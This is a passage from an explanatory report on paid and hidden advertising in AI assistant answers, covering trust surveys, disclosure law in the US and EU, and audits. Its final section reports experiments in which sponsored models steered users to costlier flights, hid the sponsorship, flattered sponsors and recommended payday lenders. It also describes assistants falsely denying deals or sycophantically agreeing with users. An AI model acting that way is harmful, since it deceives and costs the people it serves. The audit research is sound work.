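All four companies asked about advertising that respondents knew or imagined was there. None showed people an unpaid answer and asked whether someone had paid for it. The 63% and the 75% therefore measure how much people dislike paid influence in principle. A user could dislike it without suspecting that an honest answer was paid for.

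### What people do

People can lose trust in an assistant and keep using it, so the Ipsos and Forrester results don't contradict each other. Ipsos' *People don’t trust AI tools, but use them anyway* made the same point with an earlier survey, in which 58% of Americans used AI for search. Among people who use free assistants, 60% told Zappi they would stay with a free version that carried ads, 17% said they would pay to avoid ads, and 17% said they would switch to an ad-free assistant.

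There is less evidence of how people actually behave. Search Engine Journal reports that some early advertisers in ChatGPT saw users click on about 0.91% of their ads, compared with an average of 6.4% for Google Search. In Zappi's survey, 43% said they would probably visit an advertiser's website after seeing a relevant ad. The survey figure measures something different from the click rates, because one person may see a hundred ads and click on one. The low click rate in ChatGPT doesn't show distrust, since people also ignore ads they find honest but irrelevant.

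In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, more than half of the participants who saw labels and a warning still chose a sponsored book. If people often follow advice they know somebody paid for, some will also follow unpaid advice that they wrongly suspect was paid for. Others may reject it without telling anyone. A survey question about trust can't separate the two groups, although only the second loses the benefit of good advice.

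### The costs of both mistakes

A user can take a recommendation at face value or treat it as paid, and either response can be right or wrong.

| | User takes the answer at face value | User suspects payment |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody paid | Missed influence: the user may overpay, book the noisy hotel or take a less suitable drug | The user can discount the advice or look elsewhere |
| Nobody paid | The user benefits from honest advice, apart from ordinary errors | False suspicion: the user may reject good advice, and the honest operator loses trust it deserved |

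How suspicious a user should be depends on the chance of payment and on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that somebody paid, L the average loss from following a paid recommendation, and G the average loss from rejecting an unpaid one. Rejecting the advice makes sense when

p × L > (1 − p) × G, or equivalently p > G / (L + G)

Suppose that following a paid hotel recommendation costs a traveller $40 on average, while rejecting an unpaid one costs $10 in time and a worse choice. The traveller should then reject a recommendation only if the chance that it was paid for is above 10 / 50, or 20%. If that chance is 5%, as in the earlier example, trusting the answer costs $2 on average and rejecting it costs $9.50, so the traveller should book the hotel.

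Both mistakes do more harm when the advice is medical, because a patient who wrongly rejects an effective drug may suffer as much as one who takes a promoted drug that suits them less. If the two losses are equal, the threshold for rejecting the advice rises to 50%. But the patient can also check the advice with a pharmacist. At a 5% chance of payment, a check that costs $5 and reliably catches bad advice is worth making whenever the loss from following a paid answer exceeds $100. The check also catches honest errors, and the patient doesn't need to know whether bad advice was paid for or an honest mistake. Suspicion therefore does much less harm when it leads people to check an answer instead of rejecting it.

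Some sellers probably attract more false suspicion than others. In Quad's survey, 56% said they trusted an AI agent's recommendation more when it named a brand they had encountered in real life. This tendency favours companies with many shops and a lot of advertising. A small inn that an assistant recommends on its merits would look more suspicious than a large chain that had paid to be recommended.

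Honest operators also suffer, because they profit from honesty only if users can tell them apart from dishonest ones. The e-book experiment offers a rough illustration. In it, 10.7% of people reported bias when the assistant gave neutral descriptions, which stand in here for an honest operator, and 22.3% did when it persuaded openly. If each suspicious user costs an operator $10 in lost business, the honest operator loses $1.07 per user and the dishonest one $2.23, a difference of $1.16. When the assistant hid its persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, which reduces the difference to $0.39. A sponsor could then make cheating profitable by paying the operator more than $0.39 per user.

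General distrust would make this worse. If a scandal led half of all users to suspect every assistant, honest and dishonest operators would each lose $5 per user, and honesty would no longer bring any advantage. There is some evidence that distrust spreads this way. In *Suspicious minds*, Ray describes research by Peter Darke and Robin Ritchie in which people who had seen a deceptive advertisement became more distrustful of other companies' advertisements, and the effect was still present 24 hours later.

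Forrester applies similar reasoning to Anthropic, which sells no advertising in Claude and ran a campaign to say so. Forrester argues that because Altman changed his mind about advertising at OpenAI, consumers have little reason to believe Anthropic won't do the same. This doubt about the future is reasonable, but users who extend it to Claude's present answers would be blaming Anthropic for something OpenAI did.

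Suspicion of payment can do some good even when it is wrong. OpenAI switched off its irrelevant app suggestions after users complained about ads, although probably nobody had paid for the suggestions.

### What a general warning does

A general warning, such as a notice that an assistant's answers may contain advertising, applies equally to paid and unpaid answers. It may therefore help readers notice paid influence they would have missed, but also lead them to suspect it where there is none. The balance between these effects depends heavily on how common paid answers are.

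Suppose that 500 of 10,000 recommendations are paid, and that a warning raises the share of paid recommendations that users suspect from 22.3% to 39.9%, as the warning and labels together did in the e-book experiment. Suppose it also raises suspicion of unpaid recommendations by five percentage points, an invented figure. Users then suspect 88 more paid recommendations and 475 more unpaid ones. If they reject everything they suspect, then at the costs in the hotel example the warning saves them 88 × $40 = $3,520 and costs them 475 × $10 = $4,750. It saves more than it costs only if it raises suspicion of unpaid recommendations by less than about 3.7 points. A label attached only to paid recommendations would be less likely to cause this problem, although users might assume that every unlabelled one was unpaid.

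Most experiments with warnings have measured only their benefits. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants discussed policy issues with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them on behalf of a campaign. Some saw a card that identified it as an AI, and others saw the same card with an added explanation of its persuasive purpose and methods. The explanation reduced persuasion by 6.83 points (95% interval 4.40 to 9.26), and the reduction appeared across all 60 issues. The explanation also worsened people's opinion of the campaign, while the plain AI notice did not. This is stronger evidence than the e-book experiment that a warning can work. But the warning was true for everyone who received it, so the experiment can't show how the same card would affect an operator whose chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone.

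*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about flattery with 2,610 participants. A banner that called the AI sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter and agree, slightly lowered people's trust in its moral judgement (by 0.18 standard deviations) and their view of its objectivity (by 0.11). A basic notice that they were talking to an AI changed neither. The warnings had little effect on how far people followed the AI's advice. If warnings about advertising worked the same way, they would slightly damage an honest operator's reputation and do little to protect a dishonest operator's users.

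Vaguer disclaimers may hardly affect either mistake. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants gave 378 ratings of AI advice that carried various disclaimers. Their trust averaged 3.94 on a five-point scale, and they generally found the advice credible whichever disclaimer they saw.

None of these experiments measures false suspicion directly, because none compares how often people suspect payment in unpaid answers with and without a warning about ads. The published results of Tang and colleagues and of the e-book experiment also lack this comparison. The e-book experiment does offer a clue. When the assistant merely put the sponsored book first, only 37.6% of the books that participants named as favoured were sponsored. Participants mostly suspected the wrong books, but their session did contain paid placement.

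A direct test would need four groups, one for each combination of promotion or no promotion and warning or no warning. It would have to record both what people suspected and whether they rejected a recommendation that was good for them. In the hotel example, the warning stops being worthwhile if it raises false suspicion from 10.7% to 14.4%. Detecting a rise of that size would take about 1,260 people in each of the two groups without promotion, while the e-book experiment had about 400 in each condition.

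## What disclosure rules cover and leave out

Labeling each paid recommendation would avoid much of the false suspicion that a general warning causes, provided operators label the right answers. Laws that predate AI assistants already prohibit hidden advertising in the United States and the European Union. Legislators in both have also proposed rules that deal more specifically with payments for AI answers.

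### American law in force

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), a practice, statement or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A fact is material if it is likely to affect what the consumer decides. Section 5 doesn't mention labels, search engines or AI, so the FTC has issued guidance on how it applies to particular kinds of advertising.

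The FTC's 2015 guidance on native advertising treats an advertisement as deceptive if people can't tell that it is one, even when all its claims about the product are true. An operator that took money to praise the hotel in Santa Fe would have to disclose the payment even if the courtyard was as lovely as the answer claimed. Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, an endorser must disclose any connection to the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that might affect how much weight people give the recommendation. A free product can be such a connection. The 2023 revision extended the term "endorser" to anything that appears to be a person, group or institution, which includes computer-generated influencers. An assistant might also qualify, since users probably take its recommendation as its own view or its operator's, not the hotel's.

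The closest precedent is a set of letters that FTC staff sent to search engine companies in 2002 and 2013. The staff reasoned that people expect ordinary search results to appear in order of relevance. A result whose position was paid for is therefore an advertisement, and users must be able to distinguish it from the rest. In 2013 the staff added that this would remain true as search technology changed, and gave the example of someone asking a voice assistant for a restaurant. An AI assistant that searches the web and names three hotels does much the same thing.

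The FTC has also acted against paid rankings. In 2020 it settled with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The FTC alleged that LendEDU had called its rankings objective while selling places in them, and the company agreed to pay $350,000.

None of these standards requires the FTC to reconstruct a baseline answer. Qiu and Mei's definition of commercial influence requires evidence that the intervention changed what the assistant recommended or what the user chose, but under section 5 it is enough that reasonable users would have given the recommendation less weight if they knew about the payment. An investigator with a copy of the contract could therefore win a case without running the assistant ten thousand times. The FTC can also compel companies to hand over documents, which users can't do.

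However, the guidance and the letters do not bind anyone by themselves, because the FTC still has to prove a breach of section 5 in each case. For a first breach, it can usually get an order to stop but not a civil penalty.

### How the FTC has applied section 5 to AI

In a May 2023 blog post, FTC staff wrote that people should know if an AI product is steering them to a website or product because of a commercial relationship. The post was advice, not a ruling. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that in January 2025 the FTC issued an order against DoNotPay over allegedly deceptive claims about what its AI "robot lawyer" could do. That case concerned the company's own marketing, and nobody alleged that a third party had paid to influence the answers.

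On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on how the ban on deception applies to companies that market AI systems. According to Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026), technical errors and hallucinations (false statements a model produces without anyone intending them) would not automatically break the law. A deliberate change to factual output could be deceptive if the company did not adequately disclose it. This is close to the distinction between honest error and other causes of a bad answer, since the test would depend on the operator's conduct rather than the answer's quality.

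The FTC's draft policy statement was concerned with politics rather than payment. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported that it was aimed at chatbots whose responses reflect "ideological objectives", and that it could affect companies that train models to avoid discriminatory answers. But BCLP (2026), also a law firm, reads the draft as treating deception about an AI system's objectives as a breach of section 5. By that reasoning, an operator would also be in breach if it promised independent answers while its system prompt favoured a sponsor. BCLP adds that a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency issues. The FTC took comments on the draft until 31 July.

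A 2025 Utah law regulates advertising in chatbots that offer mental health support. Such a chatbot may promote a product in conversation only if it identifies the promotion as an advertisement and discloses any sponsorship or business affiliation behind it. The law also prohibits the supplier from using what people type to target advertisements at them. It doesn't apply to a general assistant recommending hotels.

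### European law in force

The main European rule is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever it is based, as the explanatory text of the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) confirms. Under Article 7, hiding the commercial intent of a practice is misleading if it is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

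An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority doesn't have to show that they affected anybody's decision. One entry prohibits paid promotion disguised as editorial content. A 2019 amendment added another, which prohibits showing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. The amendment defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents them. According to its preamble, payment can be indirect, for example when a seller accepts a higher commission in return for a better position. An ordinary membership fee would not count unless its purpose was to improve the ranking.

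An assistant that searches for hotels and names three of them is plausibly providing ranked search results. That description is less plausible if the user asks for general advice and the model answers without searching. An authority could then rely on Article 7, but would have to show the likely effect on the user's decision.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a more detailed labelling rule. Under Article 26, an online platform must label each advertisement and identify the advertiser, the payer if different, and the main reasons the user is seeing it. But the act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and distributes it to the public at its users' request, and this definition does not fit a chatbot writing a reply for one person well. Hogan Lovells calls the position of AI agents under the act uncertain. The Commission is assessing the question, and Italy's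 communications and competition authorities already disagree about it. The EU's AI Act clearly applies to assistants, but Goodwin (2025) notes that it places minimal obligations on chatbots unless they are explicitly manipulative.

Authorities have begun to apply European consumer law to AI assistants, though mainly to matters other than payment. In 2025, Italy's competition authority investigated whether DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false, and closed the case after the company offered better warnings. In the United Kingdom, which has its own consumer law, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on AI agents in March 2026. The CMA says consumer law covers the actions of a company's AI agent in the same way as those of its staff, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

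### The AI Advertising Disclosure Act

On 25 August 2026 Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced a US House bill on paid content in AI answers. His office's *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026) argues that an AI tool may give a single combined answer without revealing whether commercial interests shaped it, while search engines must label advertisements. It cites a study in which almost all the AI models tested preferred sponsored flights to cheaper ones. This result isn't evidence that an operator has sold its answers. Two consumer groups have endorsed the bill, which both chambers of Congress would have to pass.

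The text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) covers chatbots and AI search summaries whose operators have more than 50,000 monthly users. An operator would have to disclose four things:

- a product, service or company that appears in an answer because of a commercial arrangement
- the influence of such an arrangement on general advice, including through a ranking or an omission
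- the use of a system prompt, retrieval source or fine-tuning data that a third party provided or funded under such an arrangement
- any affiliate link or referral code, which earns the operator money when a user buys something

The disclosure would have to be in plain language, visible without scrolling, and shown with or before the paid material. It would also have to remain in the conversation when the user saved or shared it. It would describe the kind of relationship, such as a paid promotion, but unlike the DSA, the bill doesn't explicitly require the sponsor's name. A traveller who saw "sponsored" above a paragraph about five hotels wouldn't know which one had paid.

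The operator would also have to keep an internal register of every outside deal that influences the assistant's content, and update it in real time. Users could ask whether any answer in a conversation was subject to a deal. An operator could not tell its assistant to deny a commercial relationship when a user asked directly, or present sponsored content as the product of the AI's own reasoning.

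A violation would count as a breach of an FTC rule, which can carry civil penalties from the first offence. State attorneys general could also sue. Anyone injured by a violation could recover their actual financial loss or up to $1,000, whichever was greater, and a court could triple this if the operator acted knowingly. A traveller who lost $40 on a noisy hotel would then have reason to sue rather than just complain, but only if they found out about the payment. The bill would give them two years to sue from the date they discovered the violation or reasonably could have.

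### What the bill's definitions leave open

Under the bill, a commercial arrangement exists when an exchange of money, data, preferential access or "other consideration" affects what an AI answer contains. "Other consideration" is usefully broad and could cover the earlier example of an operator that favours a retailer because the retailer buys its software.

But a deal counts only if it influences the content, which brings back the problem of the baseline. An operator could leave a contract out of the register by saying that its tests found no effect on the answers. Outsiders would then have to measure the influence to show that the contract belonged there, even though the register is partly meant to help people look for influence. A safer rule would require operators to register any deal that could affect answers and let auditors find out whether it does.

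The definition also doesn't specify who must be party to the exchange. Suppose the hotel in Santa Fe pays a marketing agency to write pages for AI systems, and an assistant retrieves one. A third party has then paid for a retrieval source that influenced an answer. Read literally, the bill might require the operator to disclose a deal it doesn't know about. Another part of the bill defines sponsored content as the result of an arrangement between the operator and a third party, so the drafters probably didn't intend this.

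The wording on omissions leaves a gap in the opposite direction. The bill mentions paid rankings and omissions only in general answers to questions "not framed as product queries". That wording covers a question about how to spend a weekend in New Mexico, but not a request for a quiet hotel in Santa Fe, which is a product query. If a hotel chain has paid the operator to leave a nearby inn out of the hotel answer, the inn is not a product that the answer mentions, either. The operator might still have to disclose the deal, perhaps because the answer recommends the chain instead or because the chain funded a line in the system prompt. Magaziner's office lists the omission of competitors among its concerns, so this looks like a drafting mistake that Congress or the FTC could correct.

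Disclosure rules are harder to apply to fine-tuning data. Once a model has learned from a sponsor's examples, every answer it gives comes from weights that those examples helped to set. An operator that took the bill literally might put the same notice on answers about hotels and answers about algebra, which would make the notice a general warning. If only the answers that the sponsor's data actually influenced needed a notice, the operator would have to identify them, and it can't do this one answer at a time, for the same reasons that a user can't. A more workable rule might require a notice on answers about the sponsor's market, along with a public statement that the model's training included sponsored data.

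Ordinary licensing deals could have a similar effect. Several AI companies pay news publishers to use their articles. The bill doesn't specify whether the operator or the source must be the one paying, so an answer that drew on a licensed article might need a disclosure too. If these labels became common, users would find it harder to notice the ones about paid recommendations.

### The Digital Fairness Act

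The European Commission proposed its Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states and keeps the directive's substance, including its list of banned practices. The Commission would gain the power to investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on a text before the act can become law. Neither had taken a position when EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) analysed the proposal on 12 November. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

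The provisions taken from the directive would still prohibit hidden advertising in an assistant's answer. Article 11 adds detailed duties for influencers, who would have to label each paid post "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". Article 3 defines influencer marketing as the work of traders who use their popularity with an audience to promote products for payment, which doesn't describe an assistant well. The proposal would also guarantee access to human customer service, which would help people stuck with a company's chatbot but doesn't concern paid recommendations.

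The new material on AI, in Articles 26 and 27, covers software that can make contracts for a consumer. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, explains how this would work. When consumers first use such an agent, they choose whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet certain criteria (such as those above a set price), or none. But if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever they chose. The proposal's preamble lists sponsored suggestions and a merchant's preferences among products as examples of conflicts.

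William Fry describes this as a duty of loyalty. An agent funded by subscriptions could book a hotel without asking, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time. The rule therefore gives operators a commercial reason to avoid conflicts of interest, because agents that keep asking for permission are less convenient. In *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, Dolejš reports that Christoph Busch says the disclosure duty should prevent agents from becoming "double agents". Busch is a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, and the Commission drew on his work.

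Article 26 covers only software that can act for its user. An assistant that recommends a hotel but leaves the traveller to book it appears to fall outside the article, so the user would have to rely on the older provisions. Adding a booking button might bring the same assistant under Article 26. The article also excludes financial services, although a paid recommendation of a loan or investment could cost a consumer far more than a poor choice of hotel.

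In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome much of the proposal but call the act's title misleading, because the act also governs shops and salespeople offline. They want the Commission to be able to update the whole list of banned practices, not only the digital section. This matters for AI assistants because new ways of selling influence may appear faster than new legislation. They leave open whether the rules protect consumers well enough when AI agents are involved.

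In a statement published as EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), three European retail associations called for effective enforcement and attention to real gaps, without new burdens on businesses that already comply. In *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, Stroebele Romero (2026) warned that one of the act's rules could become the new cookie banner. The confirmations in Article 26 carry the same risk. If most merchants pay commission, an agent would ask for confirmation at almost every purchase, and users might learn to agree without reading.

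A draft American bill goes further on conflicts of interest. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released it for discussion on 29 June 2026 and had not formally introduced it when DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) appeared two days later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would require AI agents to avoid self-dealing and keep auditable records in real time, and would bar them from using personal data for advertising. Users could not waive these protections.

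### Six cases under the rules

The table applies the rules to six ways an assistant might come to recommend the noisy hotel in Santa Fe. The entries for American and EU law in force are interpretations, because courts have not yet settled how most of these provisions apply to AI answers.

| Case | US law in force | AI Advertising Disclosure Act | EU law in force | Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
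| The hotel pays the operator for a mention | Deceptive if the operator hides the payment | Operator must disclose | Operator must disclose | Existing duty stays; a booking agent must also ask for confirmation |
| The hotel pays the operator to leave out a rival | Probably deceptive, though the guidance concentrates on what people see | Covered in general advice; possible gap for product queries | Arguably a payment for higher ranking | Existing duty stays; a booking agent that proposes the payer's hotel probably has a conflict of interest |
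| The hotel funds fine-tuning data | Deceptive if the operator hides a material payment | Covered by name, but unclear for which answers | Depends on whether the funding bought promotion or a higher ranking | Same as for a paid mention |
| The operator favours its own booking service | Deceptive only if the operator misleads users about its independence | Not covered, because no third party is involved | No payment for ranking; the general ban on misleading omissions may apply | A booking agent must probably disclose a conflict of interest |
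| The hotel's agency plants web pages without the operator's agreement | The hotel or agency may be liable | Unclear, because the definition does not say who must be party to the deal | The hotel or agency may be liable | Existing rules stay; the agent's provider has received no payment |
| The assistant makes a plain error | Not deceptive by itself | Not covered | Not hidden advertising; poor warnings about errors may be misleading | Existing rules stay |

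The rules are most consistent on paid mentions, which are also the easiest case for an investigator to find. They are less clear about paid omissions, which leave nothing in the answer to label. An honest notice would have to read something like "a hotel chain paid us not to show you its competitors". An operator would probably turn down the deal rather than publish that, so a disclosure duty might work mainly as a ban on such deals.

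Laws about payment largely don't cover self-preference, since an operator doesn't need to pay itself to favor its own products. Competition rules can cover some cases. The EU's Digital Markets Act prohibits certain very large companies, called gatekeepers, from ranking their own products above those of rivals on services that the European Commission has designated. The prohibition doesn't apply to assistants from companies that the Commission hasn't designated.

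Past disputes about apparent advertisements show how much these definitions matter. GitHub and Raycast both say nobody paid for GitHub's tip about Raycast, so Magaziner's bill would probably not have covered it unless an investigator could treat the integration between the two products as an exchange. ChatGPT's suggestion of the Target app is less clear-cut because OpenAI and Target had a commercial partnership. The FTC would have to find out whether that partnership had influenced the suggestion.

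### What a missing label means

Most answers would carry no label under any of these rules, and users would assume that nobody had paid for them. The reliability of that assumption depends on how many of the paid answers are labeled.

In the earlier example, somebody had paid to steer 500 of 10,000 recommendations. Suppose operators label half of those and never label an unpaid one. That leaves 250 paid and 9,500 unpaid recommendations without labels, so the chance that an unlabelled one is paid is 250 / 9,750, or about 2.6%. The next table also shows this chance when the unlabelled recommendation is bad, again assuming that 40% of paid recommendations and 10% of unpaid ones are bad.

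| Share of paid answers with a label | Chance that an unlabelled answer is paid | Chance after an unlabelled bad pick |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 17.4% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.2% |

If 99% of paid answers are labeled, users can be almost sure that an unlabeled answer was not paid for, even if it made a bad recommendation. If only 50% are labeled, a missing label halves the odds that the answer was paid for, and people who believed that the law had eliminated hidden payments would trust some paid answers more than they did before the rule existed.

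The averages also hide differences between operators. Suppose two operators each give 5,000 recommendations, of which 250 are paid, and one labels all of its paid recommendations while the other labels none. Overall compliance is 50%. An unlabeled recommendation from the first operator is certainly unpaid, but one from the second has the same 5% chance of being paid as any of its other recommendations. Users need to know how reliably their own operator labels paid recommendations, which an industry-wide figure doesn't show.

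Experience with influencers suggests that a legal duty alone doesn't produce reliable labels. In a review that the European Commission and national authorities published in 2024, 97% of 576 influencers posted commercial content, but only 20% systematically disclosed it. Net Influencer, a trade publication, points out that hidden advertising was already illegal in the EU. A few large AI operators with legal departments would probably comply more often than hundreds of individuals, and regulators could watch them more easily. But a paid preference in an AI answer may leave no visible sign, whereas anyone can see an expensive handbag in an influencer's post and ask about it.

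Unlabelled paid answers may also be more harmful than labelled ones. An operator loses little by labelling a payment from a good hotel that it would have recommended anyway, but it has more reason to hide a payment that moves a poor hotel to the top. If so, the figures in the last column are too low.

Penalties and the fear of a damaged reputation deter hidden deals only if discovery is likely enough. The Digital Fairness Act mainly increases the penalty. Magaziner's bill also tries to make discovery more likely by requiring a register and letting users ask.

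### Asking the assistant about its deals

A user who sees no label could ask the assistant whether anybody paid for the answer. Magaziner's bill would guarantee that users can ask, but it doesn't expressly require the reply to be correct. It would prohibit an operator from instructing its assistant to deny a commercial relationship. That prohibition wouldn't cover an assistant that falsely denied a relationship because nobody had told it about one.

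Such denials are likely because a language model can draw only on its weights and its context. The system prompt may instruct it to prefer certain hotels without mentioning that they pay. If the preference came from fine-tuning, the model has no reliable way to find out which training examples produced it or who supplied them. If an algorithm outside the model ranked the noisy hotel first because it paid, the model receives only the list. In any of these cases, an assistant could deny knowing of a deal without contradicting any information it had, and the user still wouldn't know whether one existed.

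A model could also wrongly agree that a hotel had paid, especially if the user pressed it, because it may have been trained on thousands of articles about advertising in AI. Models tend to agree with users, so an admission under questioning is poor evidence that the operator took payment.

An operator could answer users' questions better by checking its records. For each reply, its software would store which version of the system prompt was in use, which documents it retrieved and which model it used. The register would list the deals attached to each of those items. When a user asked about a reply, the software would check the stored items against the register and show the result. For the hotel in Santa Fe, it might report that a partner had paid for one line of the system prompt and name the partner.

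This would work well for prompts and retrieved documents, which operators can record exactly. For fine-tuning, the software could report that a hotel chain had funded some of the training data, but not whether that data had changed a particular answer. The accurate reply would often be "unknown", so a rule that accepted only yes or no would force operators to mislead people.

The register in Magaziner's bill is also internal, so the public could not read it. The bill does not specify how long an operator must keep old entries or how it must link them to individual answers. The FTC could demand a copy during an investigation, but the operator could already have edited it, and the edits could go unnoticed unless the system made changes detectable. Publishing the names of paying companies and the type of each deal would help researchers decide which products to test, though operators would probably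 object that this would reveal their customers to competitors.

### Whether existing law is enough

One argument for relying on existing law is that it is broad. A ban on deceiving consumers still applies when the method of deception changes. The FTC applied section 5 to search engines without new legislation. According to TLT, a British law firm, the CMA considers that consumer law can already address the risks of AI agents. The CMA can also fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover. Magaziner's bill names system prompts, retrieval sources and fine-tuning data, but not stored memory or the choice of which booking site an agent searches. Its broader clauses may well cover those, but listing techniques can encourage people to look for one that isn't listed.

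New rules also bring compliance costs and may overlap with old ones. In February 2026, before the Commission had published its proposal, lawyers at A&L Goodbody argued that a Digital Fairness Act might be unnecessary or partly duplicate existing law (Law Society of Ireland, *ALG questions need for fresh EU digital law*, 2026). PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) summarised a similar analysis, which found that existing EU laws already partly covered many of the practices. This criticism has some force for undisclosed payments to an assistant's operator, because the 2005 directive very probably prohibits them and repeating the prohibition would add little.

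Busch has long argued the opposite for AI agents. In a 2025 paper described in MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025), he called for explicit rules and warned that without them consumers could be vulnerable and businesses uncertain about the law. In Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert comments on the proposal, he argued that the proposal addresses subjects that the Digital Services Act and the AI Act leave out, such as AI buying agents. The disagreement between the two Italian authorities supports his point about uncertainty, because an operator can't easily comply with a labelling duty when regulators disagree about whether it applies.

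The two sides are partly answering different questions. Existing law probably makes it illegal for an operator to sell a recommendation secretly, but it does much less to help anyone find out that this has happened. The bans on deception don't require an operator to record which deals affected which answers or to keep old system prompts, and the disputes over app suggestions and Copilot's tips show how little outsiders can establish without such records. Employees can still report a secret deal, and the FTC can still demand emails and contracts. But if an operator deleted a sponsor's line from the system prompt the day after using it and kept no copy, even an investigator who found the contract might be unable to tell which travellers had received the paid answer.

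## What audits can find

An investigator can test an assistant even if its operator has kept no records. An audit is a planned series of these tests, and what it can reveal depends on the auditor's access. Outsiders can only ask questions and collect answers, either on the public website or through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. If the operator grants more access, an auditor might also read and change the system prompt. Auditors with the fullest access can examine the model's weights and search its training data.

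The basic method is the same at each level. Auditors change one thing, keep everything else fixed and compare many answers.

### Giving a model a sponsor

Outsiders can't remove a sponsor's instruction from ChatGPT, but anyone with API access can write a system prompt that includes one. Wu and colleagues did this with 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, to see how they handle conflicts of interest in which the best answer for the user earns the company less. The philosopher Paul Grice described cooperative conversation as one in which speakers try to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. An advertisement can break each of these rules, and Wu and colleagues derived seven conflicts from them.

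| Conflict | What would serve the company | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Two comparable flights, with the sponsored one about twice as expensive | Recommend the sponsored flight | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| The user asks to book with an airline that isn't a sponsor | Bring up a sponsored alternative | Every model did so at least sometimes |
| The model describes both flights | Lie, or flatter the sponsor | No false facts found, but Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably about 95% of the time |
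| The model mentions a sponsored flight | Hide the sponsorship | 65% on average |
| The sponsored flight has a drawback, its price | Hide the price | 21% on average, mostly among weaker models |
| The user wants help with a maths problem that the model can solve | Send the user to a sponsored study service | All solved the problem, but Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a service in 47% of answers |
| The sponsor is a payday lender and the user is short of money | Recommend the lender | Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did; the other nine models tested did at least 60% of the time |

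In the main experiment, the model worked as an assistant on a travel site, and its system prompt suggested, but did not require, that it give certain airlines priority. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial so that a model's preference for a particular airline could not distort the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the more expensive flight in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the assistants people use now. The differences between the scores are more informative, because they mean that auditors can learn little about one company's model by testing another's.

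On average, the models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users whose messages suggested a high income (64.1%) than to those who seemed poorer (48.6%). For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 62 percentage points. An auditor who tested only one kind of user could easily miss steering that affects another.

Wu and colleagues also tried to correct the behaviour by instructing the models to act only in the customer's interest. This made most models less likely to recommend the sponsored flight, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally became more likely to recommend it, often doing so more than 90% of the time. An auditor who finds such an instruction in a system prompt therefore still has to test how the model behaves.

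### What the models responded to

A second experiment varied the user's wealth and the commission. Wu and colleagues described each model's choices with this equation:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γ r cₛ

Here p is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. The prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights are cₛ and cₙ, w is the user's wealth, and r is the share of the price that the company receives as commission. The model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight is α, and β and γ measure how much weight it gives to the user's cost and the company's commission. If the sponsored flight costs $700 more, the middle term is −0.14β for a user with $5,000 and only −0.0035β for a user with $200,000.

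Most models' recommendations depended on the user's wealth, but less consistently on the commission. A replication, *Just Ask for a Table*, found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80.

An auditor who compared a sponsor paying 1% with one paying 20% would find almost no difference and might conclude that money had no influence, even though the model was promoting both. A more informative audit would compare answers to the same prompt with and without a sponsor. The main rates that Wu and colleagues report measure how often a model chose the sponsored flight when the prompt favoured it, not how much the prompt changed that choice. Without that prompt, though, a model would presumably have little reason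 to choose a comparable flight at twice the price.

### The replication and its criticisms

*Just Ask for a Table* (May 2026) repeated the experiments on ten models with downloadable weights and on two of the original 23, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the two OpenAI models in 53.0%, so the main finding was replicated on a mostly new set of models.

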